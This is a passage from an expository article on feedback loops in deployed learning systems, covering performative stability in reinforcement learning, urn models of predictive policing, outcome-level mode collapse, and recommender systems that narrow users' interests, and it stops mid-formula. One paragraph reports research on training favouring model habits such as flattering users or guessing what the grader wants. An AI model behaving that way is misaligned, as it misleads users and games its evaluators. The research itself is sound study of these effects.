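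The difference in that example is small, but the definition allows it to be large. A feed that shows only category A, to an audience whose other members have all left, is both performatively stable and degenerate.

### Policies that change their own environment

Reinforcement learning adds a difficulty, because a new policy changes the transitions as well as the rewards. Each round of retraining therefore chooses from a different set of possible state distributions. Mandal and colleagues assume that the rewards change by at most ε_r, and the transition probabilities by at most ε_p, per unit of change in the occupancy measure. To get convergence they also add a penalty of (λ/2)‖d‖², which favours policies that spread their time over many states and actions. With S states and discount factor γ, retraining converges if

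$$\lambda > \frac{12\,S^{3/2}\,(2\varepsilon_r + 5S\varepsilon_p)}{(1-\gamma)^4}$$

As before, the condition has sensitivity in the numerator, and the curvature, now supplied by λ, must outweigh it. But the required λ can be very large. For a system with two states, γ = 0.9 and both sensitivities at 0.01, λ must exceed about 41,000. With two actions per state and rewards of at most 1, the penalty then exceeds 500,000, while the total discounted reward is at most 10. A policy chosen this way would be nearly uniform and almost ignore the reward. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a real system may well settle with a far smaller penalty. However, the theorem does not guarantee that a particular deployment will.

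Mandal's 2026 paper on local and global stability examines how much stability is possible without assuming that the environment responds smoothly. The operator may deploy a *mixture*, drawing one policy at random at the start of each episode. A mixture is *locally* stable if no change of action would help on average, given how often the deployed policies visit each state. It is *globally* stable if no other policy would get more reward in the environments that the mixture produced, taking into account the different states it would visit.

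The Hedge algorithm multiplies each action's probability by a factor that grows with the action's estimated value. It reaches local stability in any environment if it weights each state by how often the policy visits it, and the remaining gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√T after T rounds. In some environments, no mixture achieves global stability.

The proof uses a *survival chain*, for example one with ten stages and two actions at each stage. One action is safe, and the other ends the run 20 percent of the time. Only runs that pass all ten stages earn any reward. In world 1 the first action is safe at every stage, and in world 2 the second is. For any policy the operator deploys, the proof assumes the world in which that policy does worse.

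Suppose the operator alternates between two nearly even policies, one tilted slightly towards each action. Each survives a stage about 90 percent of the time and the whole chain about 35 percent of the time. Changing the choice at one stage gains as much in one world as it loses in the other, so the mixture is almost locally stable. But the logs imply that always taking the first action would have guaranteed survival in world 1 and given an 11 percent chance of survival in world 2, or about 55 percent on average. If the operator deploys that policy, the policy faces world 2 and survives 11 percent of the time.

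Mandal proves that every mixture in this chain has such a gap. The example is deliberately adversarial, and few environments work against the policy this way; those with competitors or spammers come closest. It still shows why an auditor who checks one decision at a time, using states the current policy visits, can pass a system that would fail if the same data were used to evaluate it as a whole.

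Approximate global stability is possible if the transition probabilities always stay within some distance ε_P of a fixed reference, though they can vary freely within that range. A version of Hedge without the state weights then converges up to an error floor of γε_P/(1−γ)³. For γ = 0.5 and ε_P = 0.01, the floor is 0.04, and the largest possible total reward is 2. For γ = 0.9 and the same ε_P, the floor is 9 out of a possible 10, so the bound guarantees almost nothing.

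For a learner with only a limited number of its own trajectories, Mandal proves a lower bound on this floor of γε_P/(8(1−γ)), which is about 0.011 in the second case. The true floor in that case is therefore between 0.011 and 9. The survival chain shows that part of the gap would remain even with perfect knowledge of each environment, though the bound it gives is smaller.

### Patrols and urns

The theorems so far compare whole models. Urn models track how a single count affects its own later growth, so they suit systems that use their own records to decide where to go. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) used an urn model to analyse software that decides where police should patrol.

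Ensign and colleagues model a precinct with one officer and two regions. An urn contains red balls for region A and black balls for region B. Each day the officer draws a ball, puts it back and patrols the region of that colour. If the officer discovers a crime there, one more ball of that colour goes into the urn. Crime in the unpatrolled region adds no balls. They assume, in the software's favour, that an officer who visits a region finds crime at its true rate.

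If the two rates are equal, the share of red balls settles at a random value. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every final share between 0 and 100 percent is equally likely. The gain is exactly 1, because the expected share after the next draw is the same as the current share. Each new ball is a smaller fraction of the total, so the share changes less and less as draws continue. A police chief would see figures that hardly change from year to year and might mistake that stability for accuracy. If the officer instead picked a region each day by tossing a fair coin, the records would converge to equal rates.

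In the urn model, any difference in crime rates eventually sends nearly all patrols to the area with the higher rate. If the crime rate is 10 percent in area A and 11 percent in area B, B's share of patrols tends to 100 percent with probability 1, although B has only 52 percent of the crime.

The theorem gives the urn's eventual composition but not how long the urn takes to reach it, which can be extremely long. Leaving chance aside, B's count grows as the 1.1th power of A's. From equal counts, B would reach 90 percent of the urn only after A's count had grown by a factor of about 3.5 billion. When the rates are this close, luck and the starting counts matter far more than which one eventually wins. With the rates that Ensign and colleagues estimated for two Oakland districts, 3.69 and 2.82 drug incidents a day, the higher-rate district would reach 90 percent after the other's count had grown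 by a factor of about 1,200.

They simulated those districts for 1,000 days, removing each ball from the urn with a probability of 1 percent per round to mimic software that trains on recent data. The urn model came to send every patrol to the first district, although the crime rates would justify sending only 56.7 percent there. They also ran PredPol, a commercial program that police in Los Angeles and other cities were using, on the same reconstructed data. Its predictions fluctuated wildly between runs and didn't converge to the right ratio. All of this evidence comes from simulations, so it shows how the software responds to such data, not how patrols moved in any city.

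The proposed correction is to throw records away. If the software sends the officer to A 90 percent of the time, drop 90 percent of the crimes discovered in A and 10 percent of those discovered in B. When a fraction s of the patrols goes to A, the two regions then add records at the rates

$$s\,(1-s)\,\lambda_A \quad\text{and}\quad (1-s)\,s\,\lambda_B$$

where λ_A and λ_B are the crime rates. The factor s(1 − s) is common to both, so the urn fills in proportion to crime. One could instead keep every record and weight it by one over the patrol rate, as survey statisticians do when they sample some groups more heavily than others. In the simulations the corrected urn approached the true shares, and the corrected PredPol fluctuated around them, though still with a lot of noise.

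Cursor's pipeline made its loop worse by discarding the failures of one action. Ensign and colleagues instead discard crime records at random, with a probability that depends only on how often the policy sends patrols to the region. When patrols are split 90–10 between two regions with equal crime rates, this filter removes 82 percent of all discovered crimes. It also corrects only the bias that patrol frequency creates. If officers record more of what they see in one region than in the other, the corrected software will still learn that difference, and Ensign and colleagues say that their remedy might not work in that case.

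An urn settles at a random share if exposure is proportional to the record and success rates are equal. It ends in monopoly if success rates differ or if exposure rises more than in proportion to the record. For example, if the officer went to each region in proportion to the square of its count, a region with a 60–40 lead would get 69 percent of the patrols, and even equal regions would end in monopoly. A feed that puts the most popular item in the most visible slot works more like this example than like the proportional urn.

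### How a lead widens itself in training

Policy-gradient training also favours what already happens often, as in the Composer example. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (Sinha, Elango and Liu, 2026) gives the mathematics for a policy that picks one of several outcomes.

Outcome i has probability p_i, reward r_i and a score z_i, with p_i proportional to e^{z_i}. Its *advantage* a_i is its reward minus the current average reward. Training raises each score in proportion to its effect on the average reward, and that effect works out as

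$$\frac{\partial}{\partial z_i}\sum_k p_k r_k = p_i\Big(r_i - \sum_k p_k r_k\Big) = p_i a_i$$

The logarithm of p_i/p_j is just z_i − z_j. So, apart from a constant for the step size,

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_i}{p_j} = p_i a_i - p_j a_j$$

If outcomes i and j have the same positive advantage, the more common one gets the larger push. This makes it even more common, so its next push is larger. With only two outcomes, the equation reduces to the one for Composer's broken tool calls.

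Suppose a model solves a task by method X 30 percent of the time, by an equally good method Y 20 percent of the time, and fails the rest. Both methods have an advantage of 0.5, but X's push is 0.15 and Y's is 0.10 because the model uses X more often. If we solve the equations numerically from this starting point, X's share of the successes rises from 60 percent to about 83 percent by the time failures are down to 1 percent.

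Whether such a collapse happens depends on the rewards, the update rule and any penalty in the objective, although Sinha and colleagues call it inevitable whatever the exploration strategy or regularisation. If every outcome has the same reward, all advantages are zero and the probabilities do not drift. In the example, the failures drive X and Y apart. Under Hedge, the log-ratio changes in proportion to r_i − r_j, so two outcomes with equal rewards keep the same ratio. Many training runs also add a penalty for departing from a reference model. At the optimum of the penalised objective, two outcomes with equal rewards have the same ratio as in the reference model, but with a penalty weight of 0.01, a reward difference of 0.1 multiplies that ratio by e^{10}, or about 22,000.

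They propose dividing each outcome's reward by its probability, the same weighting survey statisticians use, so that the policy settles at probabilities proportional to reward. They tested this on grids with several equally good target regions by modifying GRPO, a common method that scores each answer against the average of a group. On a two-dimensional grid with four such regions, ordinary GRPO put most of its probability on one region. The modified version found all four and cut the distance from the intended distribution from 0.028 to 0.003. On a four-dimensional grid the improvement was much smaller, from 0.00052 to 0.00037. An operator won't always want probabilities proportional to reward, because an answer worth half as much as the best one would still appear half as often.

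A trained model also has habits that appear across many different outcomes, such as flattering the user or guessing what the grader wants. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, extends the analysis to such traits. Its framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, measures how much different training pressures contribute to making a trait more common, and the team checked it on several training pipelines. One prediction is that more varied training, with the same computing power, favours strategies that work across environments. A trick that is rewarded in one environment out of a hundred is reinforced only there, whereas guessing what the grader wants can be rewarded in all of them.

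*Physics of RL* reaches a similar result in a toy model. Reasoning about the reward can be very rare at the start and still dominate by the end if the training is varied enough. The rarer it is at first, the more variety it needs. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* also describes rich-get-richer dynamics, and focuses on how a model's state before reinforcement learning affects the result. When a deployed system is retrained on data from its users, the starting point is the previous version's behavior, so a habit can gain an early advantage long before anyone designs a reward around it.

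### Slow start, fast growth, saturation

A loop with a gain above 1 usually looks harmless at first. At g = 1.2, a deviation of 0.1 percentage points takes 25 rounds to reach 9.5 points but only ten more to reach 59. Growth then must slow, since no share can exceed 100 percent.

How long each phase lasts depends on the mechanism. For a behaviour with a constant reward advantage over its only alternative, the equations above give these shares of the time it takes to spread from 1 to 99 percent of answers:

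| Share of answers | Policy gradient | Hedge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 percent | 44% | 26% |
| 10 to 90 percent | 12% | 48% |
| 90 to 99 percent | 44% | 26% |

Under the policy gradient, the behaviour is either rare or nearly universal for most of its history, and it crosses the range between in an eighth of the time. Someone who checks the chart at regular intervals could easily miss the crossing. A flat line at the end isn't evidence of a healthy balance, because the line also flattens when the loop can't grow any further.

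### What damps a loop

*Fading* lowers the gain directly, because the gain is the fraction of a deviation that survives to the next round by itself plus the fraction the loop adds. In the leaning feed, 0.5 of the gain comes from videos the user abandons, which leave the state unchanged, and 0.3 comes from the policy's response. If 70 percent of an acquired taste lasts until next week and extra exposure restores another 40 percent, the gain is 1.1 and the taste grows. If only half of the taste lasts, the gain is 0.9 and it dies out. Exposure that changes people's interests as well as their records adds another term to the gain. In loops through shared state, the feedback term also depends on the rollout share.

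Letting old data fade only stops a loop if it pulls the system back towards a neutral point. In the police simulation, both colours of ball vanished in the same proportion, so there was no such pull. Removing balls kept the urn small and gave each new record more weight, which sped the loop up. Even with equal crime rates, chance would eventually have removed one colour. Training on a shorter window of data is therefore not a remedy by itself.

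*Fatigue* makes the gain fall as the deviation grows, because viewers who have already seen a lot of A finish it less often. If the gain is 1.2 for a tiny deviation and drops by 0.02 with each percentage point of deviation, the deviation levels off at 10 points, where the gain is 1. Fatigue limits how large the deviation gets but doesn't stop the loop from starting.

*Exploration* means trying actions that the policy doesn't currently favour. The police urn already has some exploration, since the officer sometimes draws the rarer colour, but it dwindles as the lead grows. A fixed amount of exploration works better. If one patrol in ten went to a region chosen by a fair coin, the urn with crime rates of 10 and 11 percent would settle with about 70 percent of its balls for B, which is well above B's 52 percent share of the crime but well short of all the balls.

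*Outside data* can do more. Residents report crimes whether or not a patrol is near, and Ensign and colleagues worked out where the urn settles when such reports count too. Let λ* be the true share of crime in the quieter region A, and κ the total weight of the reports divided by the weighted difference between the two discovery rates. The share of balls for A then settles at the smaller of the two solutions of

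$$x^2 - (1+\kappa)\,x + \kappa\lambda^* = 0$$

When the crime rates are 10 percent in A and 11 percent in B, and reported and discovered crimes get equal weight, B ends up with 53.6 percent of the balls instead of all of them. The correct figure is 52.4 percent. A modest share of real data similarly helps language models trained partly on their predecessors' text.

The formula assumes that residents report crime at its true rate and that patrols don't affect how much they report. When Ensign and colleagues gave PredPol many reported incidents, its predictions still seemed prone to runaway feedback unless they also filtered the discovered incidents. If people call the police more often because they see officers on their street, the reports are part of the loop too. The same is true of survey answers from users whom the feed has already influenced, or ratings that viewers give only to videos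 the feed showed them.

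## A worked example: a recommender that over-exposes some content

A feed can go from an almost even mix of two categories to showing only one, even if its ranking never misjudges what the audience currently likes. The following model is the author's illustration, and its numbers do not come from any real platform. Let d be the *appeal gap*, meaning how much more strongly the audience responds to category A than to category B. The feed shows A with probability

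$$p_A = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta d}}$$

where β sets how steeply the ranking favours the more appealing category. At β = 0 each category gets half of the feed, whatever the audience likes. At a very large β, A gets almost everything as soon as it leads. After each round, say a week, the gap becomes

$$d' = 0.9\,d + 0.4\tanh\!\left(\frac{\beta d}{2}\right)$$

The first term describes fading, which removes 10 percent of the gap each round. The second describes the effect of exposure. The quantity tanh(βd/2) is A's share of the feed minus B's, so a round that shows only A adds 0.4 to the gap, and an evenly split feed adds nothing.

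While the gap is small, tanh(βd/2) is close to βd/2, which makes the loop gain 0.9 + 0.2β. Steep ranking (β = 2) has a gain of 1.3 and flat ranking (β = 0.4) a gain of 0.98. Both feeds start here with a gap of 0.05:

| Round | Gap, steep ranking | Share of A, steep | Gap, flat ranking | Share of A, flat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 52.5% | 0.050 | 50.5% |
| 5 | 0.18 | 59.1% | 0.045 | 50.5% |
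| 10 | 0.65 | 78.5% | 0.041 | 50.4% |
| 15 | 1.63 | 96.3% | 0.037 | 50.4% |
| 20 | 2.54 | 99.4% | 0.033 | 50.3% |

Under steep ranking, A's share of exposure rises by less than 7 percentage points in the first five rounds and more than 19 in the next five. It levels off just below 100 percent, when the gap is about 4. At that gap, fading removes 0.4 per round, which is the most that exposure can restore. A is over-exposed, because the same ranking gave it only 52.5 percent based on the audience's original preference. Under flat ranking, the gap halves about every 34 rounds.

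The gain passes 1 at β = 0.5. A feed with β = 0.6 ends up showing A 83 percent of the time, but only after more than 200 rounds. If chance had put B ahead by 0.05 at the start instead, B would have come to dominate the steep feed.

All of this depends on the assumption that seeing more of something makes people like it more. Two theoretical papers, one from DeepMind and one from Facebook, work out the consequences of that assumption in more detail.

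### Interests that run to extremes

Jiang and colleagues at DeepMind represent a user's interest in each item by a number μ, which is positive if the user likes the item and negative if not. Interests are *weakly degenerate* if, with probability 1, their distance from the starting point eventually exceeds any given bound, even if they keep coming back. They are *strongly degenerate* if, with probability 1, the distance eventually exceeds any given bound and stays above it.

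Their theorems concern a single item that the recommender shows forever. Apart from a continuity condition, weak degeneracy requires only that there is some threshold where interest at or above it always has some chance of rising, and interest at or below it always has some chance of falling. Within any bounded range, those chances never drop below some positive minimum, so a run of steps long enough to carry interest out of the range will eventually happen.

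Interest can be weakly degenerate without a self-reinforcing loop. Suppose interest halves each round and then receives a random shock drawn from a bell curve. The loop gain is only 0.5, but a large enough shock will eventually push interest past any given bound.

Strong degeneracy needs two more conditions. Each step must have a limited size, and the average step must be above some positive constant once interest is high enough and below some negative constant once it is low enough. High interest then tends to rise further and low interest tends to fall further, so interest goes to plus or minus infinity.

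To see what the recommender contributes, Jiang and colleagues simulated a user and 100 items, of which the recommender showed 5 at a time, for 5,000 steps, and averaged 30 runs. The user clicks on an item with probability 1/(1 + e^(−μ)). A click raises interest in that item by δ, and a missing click lowers it by δ. Each item has its own δ, drawn at random between −0.01 and 0.01, and starting interests lie between −1 and 1. They ranked five algorithms by how fast the user's interests moved away from the start:

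| Speed | Algorithm | How it picks five items |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest | Optimal Oracle | Takes the items with the largest δ |
| Second | Oracle | Knows the user's current interests exactly and takes the highest |
| Third | Thompson sampling | Draws a plausible click rate for each item from its record and takes the highest |
| Fourth | UCB (upper confidence bound) | Adds a bonus for items with little data, and shows new items first |
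| Slowest | Random | Picks without regard to interest |

With every algorithm except Random, the feed and the user's top interests quickly narrowed to five items.

About half of the items in this simulation have a negative δ, so clicking on them lowers interest. Interest in them drifts back towards zero, as it does for a song that someone tires of. The paper states that interest in every item runs to an extreme, but these items do not meet the condition for strong degeneracy. Recommendations still narrow, because items that people tire of drop out of the top five while self-reinforcing items stay, and a recommender that follows current interest ends up selecting those. This narrowing requires only a few self-reinforcing items.

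### Why an accurate recommender narrows quickly

The Oracle drives the feedback loop so fast because it predicts the user's current interests perfectly. It shows the five items the user is most likely to click, the clicks raise the user's interest in those items, and they remain the top five. A less accurate recommender fills some of its slots with other items.

Part of the difference in speed comes from how the paper measures distance. Suppose every item moves by the same amount each time it is shown. If five items occupy every slot, they move √5 ≈ 2.2 units per step in straight-line distance. The Random algorithm gives each of 100 items a twentieth of that exposure, so they move √(100 × 0.05²) = 0.5 units. By this measure, the concentrated feed moves about 4.5 times as fast, although the items' individual movements add up to the same total in both cases.

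The drift has a roughly constant speed, unlike the ever faster growth of a loop with a fixed gain above 1. The expected change per showing is

$$\delta\,\tanh(\mu/2)$$

When μ is near zero, this is about δμ/2. With δ = 0.01, each showing then multiplies μ by at most 1.005, so growth accelerates at first. Once the user clicks nearly every time, each further showing adds only δ to μ. From a starting interest of 1, the probability of a click rises from 73 to 99 percent in about 450 showings. The rest of the 5,000 steps can raise it by less than one percentage point, even though μ keeps climbing. Most of the measured drift therefore happens after the user's behaviour has almost stopped changing.

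Adding a little random noise to the Oracle's scores sped up degeneration. Without noise, the Oracle may keep recommending five items that started with high interest but reinforce themselves slowly. Noise occasionally brings in other items, and those with a larger δ overtake the original five. Adding more than a little noise slowed degeneration because the choices became closer to random. A little exploration can therefore lead the system to the content that reinforces itself most.

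### Exploration, new items and exposure limits

Jiang and colleagues recommend continuous random exploration and a stock of items that grows at least in proportion to time. If the stock is finite, the recommender must show at least one item infinitely often, and that item may be degenerate. In their simulations, Random and UCB stopped degenerating when the stock grew with the square root of time, and Thompson sampling stopped when it grew in proportion to time. Both Oracles degenerated at every growth rate they tried.

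The remedy works less well for categories. The paper assumes that items are independent, so interest in a new item always starts fresh. A video app receives new clips all the time, but a new football clip reinforces the same taste as the last one. An operator who counts clips could believe that the stock is growing fast enough while the number of distinct interests stays the same.

Exploration is also hard in production. *From Waste to Discovery* (2026) reports on the shopping feed of Alibaba's Taobao, where boosting under-explored content produced no significant gain in discovery. The boost brought in items with little data, and the ranking models systematically overestimated them. The team had more success collecting items that had scored highly over 30 days without reaching users, and offering them again. This source had a discovery rate 13.9 times the platform average, with about average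 engagement. But the method relies on the existing model's scores, so it is unlikely to uncover an interest that the model has wrongly scored low. The paper also measures only discovery, which doesn't show whether tastes narrow over time.

De Pasquale and colleagues use a simpler model to show the effect of recommending some content at random. A user's interest x lies between 0 and 1, and each round moves it a fixed fraction of the way towards the content shown. The feed shows content at 1 to anyone above 0.5 and content at 0 to everyone else, so small initial differences grow until the population splits. If 20 percent of recommendations are instead drawn at random from the whole range, users' interests fluctuate short of the extremes. The average content for a user who stays above 0.5 is then 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9, so their interest hovers around 0.9, which is still far from where it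 started if they began at 0.55.

Random variety also reduces engagement in that model. De Pasquale and colleagues therefore prefer to set a minimum exposure for each group of content and rank items by relevance within that constraint. Someone who likes long interviews could get an interview with a person they disagree with, instead of a random clip.

A direct way to damp the loop is to make promotion depend on recent exposure. *CLEAR* (2026) describes a recommender that keeps a counter for each user and interest. The counter rises with exposure and falls over time, and the recommender promotes an interest less when its count is high. This creates a negative feedback loop alongside the positive one. However, the counter regulates only the extra promotion, and users' responses still enter the recommender's ordinary training data.

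### When similar items share a score

*Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems* (Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues, 2021) drops the assumption that items are independent. It studies *matrix factorisation*, a method that describes each user and each item by a short list of numbers called features. Multiplying each of the user's features by the item's matching feature and adding the results gives a score s. The system predicts that the user will like the item with probability σ(s) = 1/(1 + e^(−s)), and shows items with probability proportional to e^(βs). With only two items, the rule for showing items is the same as the toy feed's formula.

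The user's real probability of liking an item differs a little from the prediction:

$$\pi = \sigma(s) + \gamma\,\alpha\,r(s), \qquad r(s) \approx 2.33\,s\,e^{-s^2}$$

Here γ, between 0 and 1, is the user's sensitivity to recommendations. The factor α is 1 − σ(s) for positive scores and σ(s) for negative ones, and keeps the result between 0 and 1. If γ = 0.5, an item with a score of 0.5 has a predicted probability of 62 percent and an actual probability of 79 percent. At a score of 2, the predicted probability is 88.1 percent and the actual one is 88.6 percent, because recommendations barely change firm opinions.

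With these definitions, the proof that no stable resting point exists is short. Users like every item with a positive score more than the system predicts, and every item with a negative score less. Retraining then adjusts the user's features u in the direction of those errors:

$$u_{t+1} = \Big(I + \sum_x c_x\, x x^{\top}\Big)\,u_t, \qquad c_x > 0$$

where x is the feature list of an item and I leaves u unchanged. If the items vary along every feature, the matrix in brackets stretches every list of numbers except zero, so u gets longer in every round. The only resting point is u = 0, where the system predicts a coin toss for every item. From any other starting point the user's features move further away from zero.

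The result follows almost directly from the assumption, because the model defines the user's real taste relative to the system's prediction. However often the system updates its prediction, the user's real taste is always stronger than predicted. Growth can also happen in every round and still be too slow to matter. At a score of 3, the real and predicted probabilities differ by about 0.002 percentage points. Kalimeris and colleagues list the speed of growth as an open question.

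They also state a stronger result, that every item's score moves away from zero if the features are uncorrelated. The proof requires at least as many features as items, and no real catalogue meets that condition. With more items than features, u can change direction as it grows, and the score of an item the user faintly liked can shrink. Their simulations support the weaker claim that scores move apart on average.

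Fading stops the gap at 4 in the toy feed, but the Facebook model leaves it out. Jiang and colleagues' framework allows for fading. In a linear version without randomness, they show that interest settles at a steady level if the loop gain is between −1 and 1. In their simulation, however, interest in an item changes only when the recommender shows that item, so it never fades on its own. If acquired tastes fade in real users, the Facebook model's lack of a stable resting point is weak evidence about where a real feed would end up.

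### How rare content takes over a feed

In one set of simulations, Kalimeris and colleagues made between 0.1 and 1 percent of 100,000 items "problematic" by giving them high values on every feature. They simulated users who already leaned towards such content. At every percentage they tested, the system became more and more likely to show these users a problematic item.

Rarity offers little protection because the ranking is exponential. If problematic items make up 1 percent of the catalogue and lead the rest by Δ in score, they fill half of the feed when e^(βΔ) = 99, or βΔ ≈ 4.6. At 0.1 percent they need βΔ ≈ 6.9. Making the content ten times rarer therefore only raises the required lead by half. (This assumes that all other items have the same score.)

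Ordinary items that resemble the rare problematic ones speed this up. They share some features, so when a user likes one, the system also raises its scores for the problematic items. In the simulations, the system first concentrated its recommendations on these similar items and then shifted to the problematic ones. The same shift could still happen if a moderator removed most of the problematic items but left the borderline ones.

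The results were less regular when the simulated system learned from 30 individual responses per round instead of averages. Scores still moved apart, but the narrowing of the feed was less evident and varied widely with the user's starting tastes.

### Facebook's live test

Kalimeris and colleagues also tested a remedy on a large video recommender at Facebook. They chose users for whom more than 25 percent of videos over a week probably contained borderline nudity, which the platform's rules allow. For half of these users, they multiplied the ranking scores of such videos by 0.1. The test ran for three weeks, with 37,000 users in each group.

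Both groups saw about the same number of borderline videos at the start, but the treated group then saw progressively fewer than the other group. The treated group's interactions with content, such as likes and comments, rose by up to 2 percent. Facebook's summary of the study omits the "up to" and reports a 2 percent rise in overall engagement.

A loop running in reverse would produce this widening difference, because less exposure leads to fewer positive responses and lower scores. But the test didn't separate the loop's effect from the direct effect of the demotion, which may also have taken time to reach every user's feed. The evidence that the demotion didn't reduce interactions is clearer.

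This result fits poorly with the theory that inspired the test. If heavy exposure had made these users want more borderline videos, taking the videos away should have reduced their interactions. Interactions rose instead, which suggests that the ranking had been showing these users more borderline videos than they wanted. De Pasquale and colleagues point out that people sometimes engage with content that offends or enrages them, so a recommender can treat such a reaction as a preference. However, some viewers may watch borderline videos without liking or commenting on them, and a count of interactions would not measure what those viewers lost.

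### Does liking reinforce itself?

Direct evidence for the central assumption is weak. *SimUSER* (2025) let 50 simulated users browse a recommender that offered only action and horror films. After more than 20 pages, they tended to rate those genres higher than before. But the users were language models, which may have reproduced a well-known idea from psychology, so the result may not show how strongly that idea holds for people. The paper calls for further validation.

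*How do you know you won't like it* (2026) argues that people learn their tastes through consumption, so interest can also rise because exposure reveals a preference they already had. Someone who always encounters the same things together has trouble telling which one they enjoy, and their judgements can shift or look inconsistent even though their tastes are fixed.

In the first weeks, discovery and reinforcement look the same on an engagement chart, because in both cases more exposure to A leads to more interest in A. Later, discovery stops once the person or the recommender has learned how much the person likes A, and any early error shrinks. Reinforcement doesn't settle at that level, so an early error keeps growing until something else limits it.

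The bedtime campaign studied by Luo and colleagues fits discovery better. The platform switched the boost off for each user after one celebrity clip, and only 18 percent of the treated group saw one, against 2 percent of the control group. One short clip is unlikely to have created a lasting taste. If it had, celebrity videos should have gained the most, but in the eight weeks after the campaign, celebrity entertainment's share of recommendations was only 0.6 percent larger than in the control group, while the share for games was 3.9 percent larger.

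Users also played a larger fraction of the videos the feed recommended in almost every category. Better matching of videos to users explains this more easily than a new preference for celebrities does, though a general increase in demand for videos would produce a similar pattern.

The effect also faded. Weekly late-night use was 13.8 percent above the control group's during the campaign and 3.6 percent above it eight weeks later. Part of the drop came from the boost ending, but a loop with a gain above 1 would have pushed the later figures up, so the loop seems to have been real but damped.

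### What happens on real platforms

Users can narrow what they see even without a recommender. Jiang and colleagues cite a 2015 study of Facebook by Bakshy, Messing and Adamic, which found that people's choices contributed more to echo chambers than the algorithm did. They take this as support for their view that a user's own dynamics determine whether interests degenerate, while the recommender only speeds up or slows down the process. Sensitivity has the same role in the Facebook model, where more sensitive users drifted faster and ended up with narrower feeds.

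Field experiments have produced conflicting results on whether recommenders narrow consumption, partly because they measure different things. *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024) describes an experiment with about 900,000 Spotify users, in which personalised recommendations made podcast listening more diverse across the platform. *The Diversity Paradox Revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026) lists Spotify's experiment among those in which recommendations reduced listening diversity. These findings can both be true. If a thousand people who all sampled the same ten shows each settle on two shows of their own, each person's listening becomes narrower while listening across the platform becomes more varied. The survey also covers an experiment at the furniture shop Wayfair, where recommendations increased the diversity of total sales, and one in which showing shoppers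 their recently viewed products reduced it.

The largest recent experiment is evidence against runaway popularity. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) compared two versions of Netflix's recommender on 8.56 million subscribers for 60 days in early 2025. One group kept the pre-test version, while the other received every improvement Netflix released. The improvements increased viewing and shifted it from the most popular titles to moderately popular ones, with little effect on the most obscure titles.

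Aridor and colleagues, who all worked at Netflix at the time, explain this by the amount of data a recommender needs. When it has little data on who would like a title, it recommends popular ones instead. A better algorithm can identify a title's audience from fewer viewings, so moderately popular titles depend less on having been shown often before. That weakens one link in the popularity loop. The experiment does not test the other link, from exposure to taste. Both groups used personalised recommendations, and the results concern total viewing, so they don't show whether individual subscribers' tastes narrowed.

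Over-exposure also depends on the recommender's design. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025) uses a model of Netflix viewers to estimate that a switch to matrix factorisation, the method in the Facebook theory, would reduce engagement by 4 percent and make viewing much less diverse. Results about matrix factorisation may therefore overstate the problem for newer systems. Netflix didn't test these effects by running the older method on its subscribers.

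### Longer simulations

Most field experiments last only weeks, but Barlacchi and colleagues simulated two years with monthly retraining. They used purchase records from 1,021 Amazon customers and listening records from 366 users of the music service Last.fm. They tried eight recommenders and varied the *adoption rate*, the probability that a user picks from the recommendations instead of choosing alone.

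They measure concentration with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when someone consumes all their items equally often and approaches 1 when a few items dominate. Users with a higher adoption rate had more diverse consumption at the end. The group's earlier paper, *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (2025), had concluded from this kind of comparison that the feedback loop increases individual diversity. But the 2026 paper follows each simulation through time and finds that individual diversity fell month after month at every adoption rate.

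The rates included zero, where users ignore the recommender, so recommendations cannot be the whole cause. The simulated users also create a feedback loop on their own, because when they choose without recommendations, 40 percent of the items they consider come from their past purchases and another 40 percent from popular items.

The measure may also exaggerate the decline, since it covers a user's whole history. A user who buys coffee and one new product every month has a coefficient of 0 after the first month, when they have bought each item once. After a year, they have bought coffee twelve times and twelve other products once each, and the coefficient is 0.42, although their habits haven't changed. A measure that covers only the most recent month would avoid this.

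The simulations are stronger evidence that concentration levels off. Across all users, purchases became more concentrated over time, quickly at first and then more slowly, much as the toy feed saturates. The size of the increase depended on the recommender and the data. On the Amazon data, one method raised the overall Gini coefficient from 0.71 with no adoption to 0.95 with full adoption, while on Last.fm the changes were mild.

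### Live recommenders trained by reinforcement learning

There is little evidence yet on whether recommenders trained by reinforcement learning proper produce stronger feedback loops. *Adaptive Loss Balancing for Noise-Robust GRPO in Generative Recommendation* (2026) reports two live tests of recommenders trained with GRPO, which scores each answer against a group average. The first test, over 15 days, found no significant gains in clicks or viewing time. The second tested an improved version for eight days and found 0.27 percent more click-through and 0.23 percent more time spent.

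Such tests can show that a new training method doesn't harm engagement in the short run, but they are too short to rule out a slow loop. If one round of the steep toy feed takes a week, category A would move only from 52.5 to 53.2 percent of the feed during an eight-day test.

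## Testing for the loop before launch

A test on last month's logs would give the steep and flat feeds from the worked example nearly equal scores, because the two feeds look almost the same on launch day. However, the steep feed later shows almost nothing but category A.

A test of this kind produces an *offline score*, which measures how well a policy does on recorded data, for example how highly it ranks the videos that users went on to watch. Offline scores are easy to compute and put no users at risk, but the recorded users were responding to the old policy. Even short-term results can be much worse than the score suggests. *Beyond Offline A/B Testing* (Bougie, Marconi et al., 2026) compared several ways of choosing a recommender's settings by measuring engagement after deployment. Settings that maximised nDCG@10, a common offline score that rewards placing relevant items near the top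 of a list of ten, raised the average viewing ratio only from 0.521 to 0.535. Settings chosen by testing the recommender on simulated users raised it to 0.589.

### The performance difference lemma

A formula known as the performance difference lemma shows what an offline score leaves out. Mandal uses it to compare an old policy π with a new policy π′ in the same environment:

$$V(\pi') - V(\pi) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_s d^{\pi'}(s)\sum_a \big(\pi'(a\mid s)-\pi(a\mid s)\big)\,Q^{\pi}(s,a)$$

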